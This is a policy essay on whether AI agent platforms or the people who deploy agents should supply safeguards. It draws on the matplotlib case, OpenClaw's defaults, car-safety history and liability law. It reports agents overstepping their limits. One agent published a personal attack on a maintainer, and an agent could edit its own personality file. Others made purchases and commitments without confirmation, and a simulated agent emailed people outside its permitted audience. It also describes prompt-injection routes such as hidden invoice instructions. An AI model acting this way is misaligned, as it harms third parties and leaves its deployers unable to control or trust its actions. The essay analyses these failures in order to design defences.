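# Built-in Safeguards and User Responsibility for Configurable AI Agents

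## What a configurable AI agent is and where its safeguards sit

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or email. Unlike a chatbot, it can send a letter as well as draft one. A platform is the product that turns a model into an agent, or the company or project that supplies that product. A deployer is the person or organisation, from a hobbyist to a bank, that configures an agent and puts it to work. Deployers can give an agent a character, passwords and permission to act alone. People disagree about who should keep such agents safe. Some would require platforms to build in protections that deployers cannot remove, while others would leave safety to deployers and hold them accountable for it. Americans had a similar argument about cars from the 1960s to the 1990s, over whether occupants should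 buckle their own seat belts or manufacturers should fit devices, such as airbags, that protect people automatically.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. The fullest account is Shambaugh's reconstruction in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose users talk to their agents through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

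The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had run the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of reach, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The agent had standing instructions to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work, and it set its own reminders. The operator supervised it with messages five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

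By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it was posted. After complaints arrived, the operator only told the agent to act more professionally. The agent ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why.

The operator also shared SOUL.md, the page of plain English that gave the agent its personality. It tells the agent that it is a "scientific programming God" and that it should hold strong opinions, not stand down when it is right, and champion free speech. Its one section of rules forbids leaking private information and being an asshole, and allows everything else. Shambaugh found none of the tricks that people normally need to get a model past its safety training. OpenClaw's stock version of the file also invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when two of the more combative lines had appeared.

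Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. Activity records from GitHub, the site where the code change was submitted, favour the first explanation. The Shamblog reconstructed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. However, the operator is anonymous, released no logs, and has reason to play down their own part. The 75% also covers two possibilities that Shambaugh did not estimate separately: the operator wrote a belligerent personality file and ignored the likely results, or the file changed gradually as the agent edited it.

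These odds are the estimate of one person, the victim, but the case is instructive on either of the first two readings. The operator's precautions, a virtual machine and separate accounts, protected the operator. Nothing in the set-up protected Shambaugh, who was a third party, someone affected by the agent's actions who had neither supplied nor deployed it.

### The layers of an agent

An agent has four layers, and different people control each.

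The model is the lowest layer of an agent. The company that trains it decides what it tends to refuse, and if that company also hosts the model, it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Rotating between providers, as the matplotlib operator did, weakens the host's oversight. Shambaugh points out that self-regulation by the big laboratories does nothing about open models running on people's own computers.

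The next layer is the platform software. A model only produces text, including requests to run a command or send a message. The platform carries out those requests, and its code can refuse them or ask a person first, so a rule at this layer holds no matter what the model writes. In OpenClaw, a session set to read-only has no file-editing tools for its own agent to call. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* notes that Claude Code, Codex and Goose, three other agent platforms, also enforce approvals in code.

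The deployer controls the configuration, which contains two kinds of settings that are easy to confuse. Some are instructions to the platform, such as a list of commands that need approval. Others, like the personality file, are only text for the model to read, which it may or may not follow. Both prohibitions in MJ Rathbun's file were of this second kind. In its case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (14 May 2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warned that such instructions can fail or drop out of the agent's memory, and it advised deployers to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can.

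The last layer consists of the accounts and tools an agent uses to interact with the outside world. The deployer provides these, but outside companies keep some control over them. Slack can limit who posts in a channel, and GitHub can suspend an account. Strangers can also gain access through this layer. For example, OpenClaw's users extend their agents with downloadable "skills", many of them written by other users. IMDA cites scans by the security firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on the main marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February.

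### What OpenClaw protects by default

OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025 as a hobby project. By 12 February 2026, Goldman (2026) was reporting security experts' warnings about it in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. The platform has changed quickly since then, and its developers counted 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0. Any statement about its defaults (the settings that apply unless the deployer changes them) therefore needs a date.

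Some of the defaults are strict. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* said that the platform "ships with conservative defaults". On an ordinary installation, its central program, the gateway, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. On most channels, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the message is not processed. Group chats must be on an approved list. *Security* lists some exceptions, including packaged "container" versions that accept outside connections and a few workplace chat channels that trust every member of the workspace.

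All of these settings govern who can reach the agent. The defaults for what the agent can then do are much looser, and on one point they loosened during the year. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026), a security notice of 3 March 2026, gave "deny" as the default for commands on a Mac that the deployer had paired with the gateway. In early April, version 2026.4.2 changed the default for commands on the gateway's machine and on paired devices to full access without permission prompts, which are requests that a person approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenClaw calls the new default "YOLO mode" in its release notes. A more neutral term is bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts or any automated check in their place. The matplotlib attack came before this change, so the change cannot explain it.

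In May, OpenClaw described the April default as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience, and not a vulnerability by itself. In July, under the heading "Recommended default", OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended a different setting, `auto`, for coding agents. In this mode, an automated reviewer looks at commands that no rule has already approved and passes doubtful ones to a person. The actual default still hadn't changed by late November. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the host ran with full access and no ordinary prompts, though a deployer could switch to a preset named `cautious` with one command.

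A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's commands can access. OpenClaw's standard sandbox has no network access or administrator rights, and the agent can read its core file system but not change it. Using the sandbox is optional, and in September 2026 OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* stated that "Sandboxing is off by default".

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 at the end of August and announced that they had cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of initial setup. This probably makes the platform easier for beginners, but they also see fewer safety choices during setup, so their safety depends more on the defaults.

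### One trusted operator

These choices reflect OpenClaw's design as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, a description its developers had widened by July to include "a team whose members trust each other". On that assumption, asking permission for each command mainly protects the operator from their own assistant, and the prompts take time. In their May guidance, the developers said that no "perfectly secure" setup exists and offered a stricter configuration to copy and paste, which blocks commands and file access until the deployer switches them back on.

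According to the September copy of OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, anyone who can message an agent equipped with tools shares the authority the deployer gave it, so people who do not trust one another need separate gateways. The developers tell deployers to assume that others can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. They usually close reports of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads to divert it from its user's task) unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. They write that most failures are simple cases in which someone messages the agent and it does what they asked.

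This seems a reasonable way to sort bug reports. But the model defines who may command the agent and does little for the people the agent acts on. By its standards, nothing failed in the matplotlib case. The model treats the operator as trusted, and the operator says that the agent used accounts they had given it and that no outsider got past a barrier.

IMDA's case study looks at the same design from the deployer's side. An OpenClaw agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it, so unless the deployer turns on sandboxing, it can open any file that user can, including stored passwords and access keys. An attacker who takes over the agent gets those passwords and keys too. Once a deployer connects the agent to a shared channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. The regulator called the configurations "permissive by default". It also reported that a public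 database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical.

The regulator's remedy is a long list of things for users to do. They should run the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, under an account with few privileges and with its own credentials. They should require human approval for irreversible actions and for messages sent on an organisation's behalf, and avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. They should also keep the stop switch and the logs where the agent cannot alter them. The logs need further attention because OpenClaw by default wrote them to a temporary folder that empties when the computer restarts. The regulator accepted that users must trade some safety for usefulness, but objected to their doing so by accident, through defaults they had overlooked.

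This is good advice, and a well-staffed deployer can follow it. OpenAI, for instance, described in 2026 how it runs persistent agents of this kind behind its own sandboxing, automated review, agent identities and monitoring. The matplotlib operator had followed some of the advice months before the regulator published it, by using an isolated machine and dedicated accounts. But the operator did not supervise the agent or require approval before it published, and those were the steps that would have helped Shambaugh. A deployer has an obvious motive to protect their own files but less motive to protect strangers, particularly if the deployer is anonymous.

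### A ladder of safeguards

Safeguards range from a sentence in a manual to a limit written into code. It helps to sort them by how much a deployer must do to go without them. Each level has a rough parallel in car devices.

| Rung | How a deployer goes without it | Example in OpenClaw | Car device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | By doing nothing | An audit command that lists risky settings | A seat belt supplied for the occupant to fasten |
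| Changeable default | By changing an ordinary setting | A pairing code for unknown senders | A reminder light or buzzer |
| Default that is hard to change | By taking a deliberate, awkward step | A device check that only a setting with "dangerously" in its name removes | An ignition interlock, which stops the car from starting until occupants buckle up |
| Non-optional safeguard | By altering the product itself | A list of credential and system folders closed to every sandbox | An airbag |

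The parallel is weakest on the lower rungs, because a buzzer alerts the driver while a default works silently. Higher rungs are also not necessarily better. Congress barred regulators from requiring the ignition interlock in 1974, soon after it was introduced.

OpenClaw has protections on every rung, but the rung a protection sits on can be misleading. The closed list of folders is a non-optional safeguard because no setting turns it off. However, it limits only what a sandbox may open, and sandboxing is off by default, so the list has no effect in a standard installation. The third rung has a similar gap, because its two policies have both been loose by default since April 2026. A command on the host normally has to satisfy both policies, one in OpenClaw's configuration and one on the machine that runs the command, and the stricter one applies. A deployer who has tightened both must therefore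 loosen both to undo the restriction, and that kind of friction makes a default hard to change.

A non-optional safeguard can set different limits for different deployers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies an action still blocks it in bypass mode. The deployer chooses which actions to deny, and the platform enforces that choice. This helps deployers who want a firm limit, but only if they write the rules.

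"Non-optional" also has to mean only that the deployer cannot switch a protection off through ordinary settings. OpenClaw is open source, so a capable programmer can delete any line of it, much as a mechanic can remove an airbag. Few people who accept a default would go that far, but a requirement aimed at determined wrongdoers would need some other means of enforcement.

The dispute over agents is therefore about which protections, if any, belong on the top rung and who should decide, which is a narrower question than whether agents should be "safe by design". The matplotlib case shows how much protections differ in their effects. Closing off system folders would not have helped Shambaugh. A compulsory permission prompt before publishing might have stopped the attack if the operator had read it, though this operator had told the agent not to ask. A log that neither the agent nor the operator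 could erase would not have prevented the attack, but it might have settled whether the operator ordered it. A registered link between each agent and its owner would have given Shambaugh someone to hold responsible.

OpenClaw's own developers decided on the April change and described it in a single line of the release notes. Singapore's regulator addressed its non-binding advice to users. Shambaugh wants the law to make operators liable for their agents, make owners traceable, and require platforms to enforce those rules.

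## The case for requiring platforms to build safeguards in

People who want compulsory safeguards accept that careful deployers can protect themselves. They worry about deployers who are careless, busy or inexpert, and about the people an agent acts on. They have four main arguments, which do not all support the same safeguards.

### Protection that needs no action

The oldest argument comes from public health. In the early 1960s William Haddon, an American physician who later became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, began sorting protective measures by how much the people they protect have to do. An active measure works only if each person does something, while a passive measure works even if they do nothing. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) illustrates the difference with a city that can either purify its water supply or tell every household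 to boil its own water.

The argument is that some people will never take a protective step, however often others urge them to, and a passive measure protects them too because it works without that step. So where a proven passive measure exists, it should take priority. Haddon wrote in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that health agencies had consistently found such measures "much more efficacious".

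Seat belts supplied evidence for the first premise. Baker and Haddon describe a trial in a community with two television cables, where viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to buckle up. The campaign, which would have cost about $7 million nationally, did not increase belt use. Ignition interlocks worked better, but early results showed that nearly half of drivers in cars with one still did not wear belts, compared with about three-quarters in cars without one. An airbag needs no action from the driver, and it works whether the crash began with a drunk driver, a failed brake or an icy road.

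Haddon also pointed out that people can often reduce damage without knowing exactly what causes it. Pasteurisation, for example, protects milk drinkers from germs that nobody has identified. This matters for agents because investigators may never learn why one misbehaved. The cause of the matplotlib attack is still uncertain, but a barrier between the agent and its blog would have worked the same way regardless.

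Haddon thought that stressing individual responsibility led to blaming victims and distracted attention from the few executives who could change the product. He did not reject measures aimed at individuals, but asked that they be judged like any other measure, by how much harm they prevented. Baker and Haddon also rejected the saying that a measure is worth it if it saves just one life, since the same money might save more lives elsewhere. The argument therefore favours passive safeguards only where they prevent more harm than other measures would for the same money.

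### One supplier and a million deployers

A platform's deployers all run much the same code, so they face many of the same hazards. The supplier can fix such a hazard once, whereas each deployer has to learn about it and repeat the fix. Legal scholars call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least cost avoider". If the duty to prevent harm should fall on that party, it should usually fall on the supplier.

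Suppose a million deployers each spend one hour securing an installation. That adds up to a million hours, or about 500 working years. A supplier could assign fifty engineers to the problem for a year and still use only a tenth of that time. But a compulsory prompt that takes each deployer ten minutes a week would consume more than eight million hours a year. The argument for built-in safeguards is therefore strong for protections that run silently, such as a sandbox, and much weaker for those that require repeated input.

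Few hobbyists could match the expertise behind IMDA's advice for OpenClaw's users, which drew on the experience of other government bodies and of companies including Microsoft, Tencent and Grab. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) says that hidden instructions, excessive permissions, weak isolation and poorly controlled extensions make one another worse. A deployer who fixes one of these problems may still be exposed through the others, and the paper concludes that developers must build the safeguards into the architecture.

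Responsibility can depend on control as well as cost. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, takes British law on self-driving cars as its model. When a car drives itself, responsibility for its driving passes from the person inside to the manufacturer or software developer. Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. Users would be largely liable at the lowest two, and developers would become more liable as users lose control. The analogy with cars is imperfect, because a car's manufacturer decides how autonomous it can be, while a deployer can often make an agent more autonomous by changing a setting.

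### Harm to people who had no say

An agent can harm people who did not choose the risk, such as a stranger it defames. This differs from the case of a driver who leaves a seat belt undone, where an opponent of airbags can say that the driver chose a risk mainly to their own life. Precautions take deployers time and reduce convenience, but other people receive part of the benefit, so deployers will tend to take too little care. Third parties cannot make up the shortfall, since they do not control the agent's settings and may not know that it exists. Someone other than the deployer therefore has to set a minimum standard of care.

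Joshi (2025) notes in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* that most agent developers disclaim responsibility by supplying their agents "as-is", and warns that they could take the profits "while offloading all risks to the public".

This is probably the strongest of the four arguments when applied to agents, and it depends least on the comparison with airbags. But it does not by itself show that the remedy should be a design rule, because a deployer who had to compensate victims would also take their losses into account. It supports a mandate most directly where victims cannot find the deployer, as with the anonymous matplotlib operator, or where the deployer could not pay.

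### Risks that buyers cannot see

*Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a May 2026 essay, argues that regulators have to step in because competition does little to remove dangers that buyers cannot judge. Buyers reward qualities they can judge, which for a car include price, fuel economy and styling. They cannot judge a rare danger hidden in the design, just as a patient in 1960 could not tell whether the sedative thalidomide would cross the placenta. The essay puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the market will remove such dangers this time. It says that every study has contradicted the idea that consumers choose safety if they value it, but names none of them.

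A supplier can detect rare risks much sooner than a single customer can. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 tasks, and a small firm gives it twenty tasks a day. On average, the first mistake will come after 500 working days, or about two years. Until then, the firm's own experience will suggest that the agent is safe. A supplier with a million such customers could learn from an average of 2,000 serious mistakes a day if it collected reports of them.

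Published figures are of limited help to buyers. Joshi cites Anthropic's report that it blocked 88% of prompt injection attempts in tests of an early agent that could operate a computer. A buyer cannot use that number to estimate the risk to their own mailbox unless they know which attacks the company tried and how attackers would adapt.

Better testing might help buyers judge how safe an agent is. *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, a 2024 essay by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier in The Regulatory Review, credits the Insurance Institute's published crash tests with making safety a competitive advantage. Comparable tests for agents would weaken the argument that safeguards should be mandatory because buyers can't judge safety themselves. The tests would do less to protect third parties, who do not choose the product.

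### Crashworthiness

No supplier can build an agent that never fails, which is a difficulty for all four arguments. American courts dealt with a similar difficulty in car design. In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism into his head. Larsen claimed that the car's design had caused or worsened his injuries, but not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, so it had no duty to make cars safer in them. Another federal appeals court had accepted that reasoning in 1966.

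In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected it. The court wrote that collisions were "statistically inevitable", so a manufacturer had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused, though it did not have to build an "accident-proof or fool-proof" car. The court sent the case back without deciding whether General Motors had been careless. Under the resulting doctrine, called crashworthiness, a manufacturer is liable only for the additional injury that its design caused. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), the Fourth Circuit described the old and new rules and named *Larsen* as the primary authority for the new one.

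Choi (2019), in *Crashworthy Code*, proposed extending the doctrine to software. Programs are too complex for programmers to guarantee that they will never crash. Even unlimited checking could leave "errors so basic a jury would be appalled", as Choi put it in a remark quoted in Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of the article. Choi therefore wanted courts to ask the narrower question of whether the maker had built in adequate fault tolerance, meaning known techniques that limit the damage once a failure has begun.

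The idea fits agents well. The collision corresponds to a model misreading a request or obeying an instruction hidden in an email. The injury corresponds to what the agent then does with its accounts, which the platform's code can limit. OpenClaw's developers advise deployers to set such limits themselves, but under Choi's reasoning, much of that work would fall to the maker.

The analogy has two gaps. First, Choi was writing about self-driving cars, drones and medical devices, which injure people physically, whereas agents often damage finances or reputations. Interface warns that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, may not cover purely economic losses. Second, courts apply the crashworthiness standard after someone has been hurt, so a regulator would have to translate it into requirements that a platform could meet beforehand.

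### What a mandate could contain

A mandate built on these arguments might have six requirements:

- Confirmation: the platform waits for a person's approval before an irreversible or public act, such as a payment or a blog post.
- Isolation by default: the agent's commands run in a sandbox unless the deployer chooses otherwise.
- Authenticated access: the agent takes orders only from people whose identity the platform has checked.
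- A working stop control: a person can halt the agent, including its scheduled tasks, and the agent cannot override the order.
- Action logs: the platform records what the agent did, on whose instructions and with whose approval, and neither the agent nor the deployer can alter the record.
- Spending limits: code outside the model caps each payment and the total over a period.

If suppliers had to isolate agents by default, deployers could still switch the sandbox off. The other five safeguards could be mandatory, although a deployer might still set the amounts or choose who has access.

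Haddon's argument supports only the safeguards on this list that keep working when the deployer pays no attention, which are isolation, authentication and spending limits. Confirmation and the stop control are active measures, because they work only if someone reads the request or notices the problem. The case for requiring them has to rest on the other arguments and on evidence that people watch their agents.

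The stop control has attracted the most political interest. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that California's governor has ordered agencies to draft rules that include a "kill switch", an idea he vetoed in 2024. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off or when. These questions are easier to answer when an agent's own deployer holds the switch. If the supplier held it, one order could halt the agents of thousands of firms.

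In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a different list as part of a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for courts to apply to developers. Its "constraint verification gates" would make an agent describe any high-risk act and get approval first. Yao counts sandboxing, spending caps and previews as ways to enforce this requirement, so the gates cover three of the six items above. "Forensic logging" matches the action logs, and Yao adds that courts could hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. "Runtime grounding" requires periodic checks that a long-running agent is still pursuing its user's goals. A stop control partly serves the same purpose, but it depends on a person noticing the problem.

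The remaining part of Yao's standard, "epistemic transparency", would require agents to show their sources and degree of confidence when people might rely on their advice. None of the six items covers this. Authenticated access, which keeps an agent from taking other people's orders, has no clear place in Yao's four parts because Yao is mainly concerned with agents that depart from their own user's plan.

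Yao also considers deployers who knowingly choose an autonomous mode. An informed and specific choice could shift some of the blame to them. It would not excuse a platform that treated permission to send replies as permission to invent damaging claims about someone, unless the platform had given detailed warnings, limited the permission or checked again first. On this view, a platform could offer a bypass mode only for some actions.

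### An agent at a small firm

A wholesaler with five employees might use an agent to read incoming mail, answer customers and pay suppliers' invoices. A fraudster could email an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has a new bank account number and a hidden instruction to pay at once.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The payment, if the owner checks the account number | A request that the owner approves without reading, or an act the platform treats as routine |
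| Isolation by default | A malicious attachment that tries to copy files or passwords from the owner's computer | Misuse of the mail and payment accounts, which the agent needs for its work |
| Authenticated access | A stranger who messages the agent and tells it to pay | The hidden instruction, which arrives in mail the agent is supposed to read |
| Stop control | Further payments, once someone notices | Everything the agent did before then |
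| Action logs | Nothing directly, though they show what led to the payment | The loss itself |
| Spending limits | Any loss above the cap | Small thefts, and harm that involves no payment |

The spending limit is the most dependable part of this case, provided it covers totals as well as single payments. A cap of $500 per payment would still allow twenty payments of $499 in one night. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit the loss over a weekend to $2,000, even if nobody checked the agent until Monday. The firm would then need a separate way to approve large genuine invoices.

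Confirmation works only if the platform recognises when to ask for it. Joshi describes a user who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for $31 in total without asking, although OpenAI had said Operator required user confirmation. In a case Yao takes from the *New York Times*, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A spending limit on his bank account would not have prevented this, because the agent made the commitment in a message.

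The hidden instruction needs a more specific defence. NCC Group's *Securing Agentic AI* suggests giving each email to a subordinate agent that has no tools and can return only "true" or "false" to indicate whether the email is urgent. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is one of those two values, so the worst result is a wrongly flagged email. The wholesaler's agent needs more from an invoice, including an amount and an account number. A fraudster's account number has the correct format, so the code would also have to compare it with a list of known suppliers, and only the firm can provide that list.

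Together, the listed safeguards protect money better than they protect people from what an agent writes. An agent can send a customer a false accusation without spending money or opening the owner's files, so only confirmation might catch it in time. Yao's definition of a high-risk act includes anything that affects a third party, which, read literally, covers every email to a customer. Requiring the owner to approve them all would turn the agent into a drafting tool, but exempting routine replies might let the accusation through. Supporters of a mandate have to decide which messages need approval, and any choice gives up either some usefulness or some protection.

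### The objection that a list ages

Critics can also object that any fixed list of safeguards will soon be out of date. OpenClaw's developers release new versions more often than most legislatures can amend a statute. A law that required a particular kind of sandbox or pairing code might force platforms to keep it long after attackers had learned to bypass it, or after engineers had found something better.

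Supporters can reply by proposing a performance standard, which sets a result and leaves the method open. For cars, such a standard can limit the force on a test dummy in a crash at a given speed. The Eighth Circuit took a similar approach in *Larsen* when it tied the duty of care to the state of the art and prescribed no device. Yao allows for several ways to keep a long-running agent on course, including outside checks, limits on the number of tool calls and permissions that expire. For the wholesaler's agent, a regulator could require that a stop order end all outgoing activity within a set number of seconds, or that hidden instructions almost never lead to a payment.

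This answers much of the objection, but someone then has to measure the result. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that an agent obeyed hidden payment instructions less than once in 1,000 attempts would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The finding would apply only to attacks like those tested, so testers would have to keep adding new ones, much as the Insurance Institute keeps updating its crash tests. Some results are also hard to define in advance, such as treating strangers fairly in an email.

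Yao's standard is easier to check because it mostly requires a platform to have certain features, which a court can verify from the code, logs and interface without statistics. However, a confirmation step could satisfy the standard even if most users clicked through it, a risk Yao acknowledges. A performance test would reveal this problem only if it included those users.

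## The case for leaving safeguards to those who deploy agents

A performance test can cover only the users, accounts and data that the tester thought to include. People who would leave safeguards to deployers think that most of the risk comes from what the tester left out, which often only the deployer knows about. They argue that a single rule for every agent will fit most agents badly, and that deployers who are accountable for the results will choose better safeguards. This argument does not require believing that agents are safe.

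### What only the deployer knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a planner can never collect all the knowledge a good plan needs, because it is scattered among many people. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to AI. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would have to know what the sensors can do, the state of local roads, and how each person weighs safety against convenience. Engineers could perhaps tell them about the sensors, but no survey could supply each person's preferences, because people often discover them only when they have to choose.

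An agent's developer may not know basic facts about its use, such as which mailbox it can open and whether anyone has a backup. A hobbyist might run an agent on a spare laptop with no personal files, while a hospital lets one read patient records. A compulsory sandbox would add little to the hobbyist's laptop, which is already isolated. The hospital needs much more than a sandbox, because its agent might show a record to the wrong member of staff, and only the hospital knows who is treating whom. A daily spending cap of $1,000 could block the hospital's routine orders and still let the hobbyist's agent spend the equivalent of a month's rent.

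*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on AI Snake Oil, applies similar reasoning to models. A phishing email is usually an ordinary message asking someone to click a link. The harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid all phishing only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly discussing deliberate misuse and thought the argument was weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket claims that safety is or isn't a model property, because some protections work best in the model and others work best where people use it.

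The argument from local knowledge is also weaker against platforms than against model developers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, concludes that a model's provider cannot fully foresee risks that come from particular tools and surroundings. A platform's software, by contrast, can detect that an agent is about to email 200 people, although it cannot tell whether they agreed to hear from the sender. The need for that local knowledge is a good reason to let deployers set the limits, but it does little to justify platforms leaving out the means of enforcing them.

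### A simulated firm in Hong Kong

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested how much a deployer's instructions matter. The study is about small firms but simulated only one, a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a compliance consultant two days a month and no security team. An agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The firm's rules allowed it to write only to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. The database held 415 invented contacts, and in the main comparison only 14 met all three conditions.

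One version of the agent's instructions stated the three conditions in a sentence. The other said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". In both versions, a simulated manager sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. None of the messages told it to break a rule. Voroshilov ran each version 15 times with the same DeepSeek model and recorded whether the agent searched for people outside the approved audience and whether it emailed them.

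| Set-up, all under six messages of pressure | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed people outside the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated, but code checks each email before it goes out | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Conditions stated, with limits on searches, a check before sending and a log | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

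Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 in about one in 400 such experiments. (The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first set-up, but that figure comes from runs with only three messages.) In the worst run the agent emailed 220 people, and the firm could not show recorded consent for 131 of them. In Hong Kong, marketing to people without their consent can carry up to three years in prison.

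Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice mattered far more than the choice of model. The experiment provides much better evidence for the effect of deployment practice than for how little the model mattered. The only other model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Voroshilov ran twice under unstated conditions and stopped early both times. GPT-4o also broke the rules, but two runs of one older model are weak evidence of how much models differ. Voroshilov also never tested the vague instructions without pressure from the manager, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The study shows that this kind of failure can happen, but does not estimate how often it happens in real firms.

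Even so, it gives the local-knowledge argument some experimental support. No platform could have supplied the three conditions, because they depended on Hong Kong law and the firm's own records. The records also affected which condition the agent dropped. With one version of the database, it ignored the professional-investor rule but followed the consent rule. With another, in which few clients had consent on record, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs. A supplier testing the agent on its own data could have missed either failure.

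The same result also weakens the case for relying on deployers to use what they know. In firms like this one, Voroshilov writes, the conditions exist in a compliance officer's head and nobody puts them into the agent's configuration, though the firm has "probably" not consciously decided to leave them out. Even when the conditions were written down, there were 4 breaches in 15 runs, compared with none when code checked each email before it was sent. The best protection therefore combined a rule only the firm could write with enforcement a platform could build in. A platform could, for instance, refuse to send bulk email until the deployer had specified who may receive it.

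### Judging the deployed system

If so much depends on configuration, a safety certificate for a product may mean little. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that banks assess each deployed agent instead. They call an agent with read-only access in a test environment a "different risk object" from the same product holding live passwords. A supplier's own tests can count as evidence, but they cannot replace an assessment of what the bank runs.

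Their proposed assessment describes the scope of a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). T is the agent's level of autonomy, from a tool that only makes suggestions to one that acts without approval. O is the setting the bank intends it for, including the customers and the country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The bank claims that the agent works reliably within those limits, and a tester can try to disprove it. A new model, tool or password may void the assessment, even if the product keeps its name.

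This supports the deployer's side on what to assess, but Hsu and colleagues do not leave every limit to whoever sets up an agent. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on an internal platform. An overly broad password template on such a platform would affect every agent at once, and nobody would notice it by examining the agents one at a time. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that the platform's software cap the powers any employee can give an agent. BNY both runs the platform and answers for its employees, so it has reason to set the cap sensibly. A company that sells a platform to strangers and disclaims liability has less reason to. The paper is a working draft and reports no trial of the scheme.

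Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, also holds that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, but would trace responsibility back through everyone who shaped the agent's behaviour, including the people who trained the model and wrote its rules. Even if risk depends on the deployment, it does not follow that the deployer alone should answer for it.

### Freedom to run software

Some opponents of a mandate would object even if regulators had all the knowledge they needed. They regard a computer as a tool that its owner may use for any lawful purpose. State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained* counts computing power among the tools, from the printing press to the personal computer, that Americans could generally explore without the state's permission. Montana was the first state to write the idea into law, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational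 Freedom* (2025) reported. Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), restrictions on the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. New Hampshire's House, however, rejected a similar constitutional amendment by voice vote in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025).

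The argument is most persuasive when someone runs an agent on their own machine, with their own files, and nobody else could be harmed. It is much weaker once the agent posts on other people's websites. A duty on suppliers to build in safeguards would also leave programmers free to edit an open-source platform. A legislature worried about determined wrongdoers might be tempted to ban such edits too, which would restrict freedom much more.

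Open-source developers object that safeguard requirements would be less practical for their projects than for companies. If certifying a platform's safeguards cost $200,000, a company with two million paying users could recover the money by charging each user ten cents. A free project with 5,000 users would need $40 per user, and its maintainers might have to pay the bill themselves. A certification rule might have ended OpenClaw while it was still a hobby project. Volunteers also cannot recall copies of their code, and anyone may publish an altered version, so a regulator would have to decide which of many people counts as the supplier.

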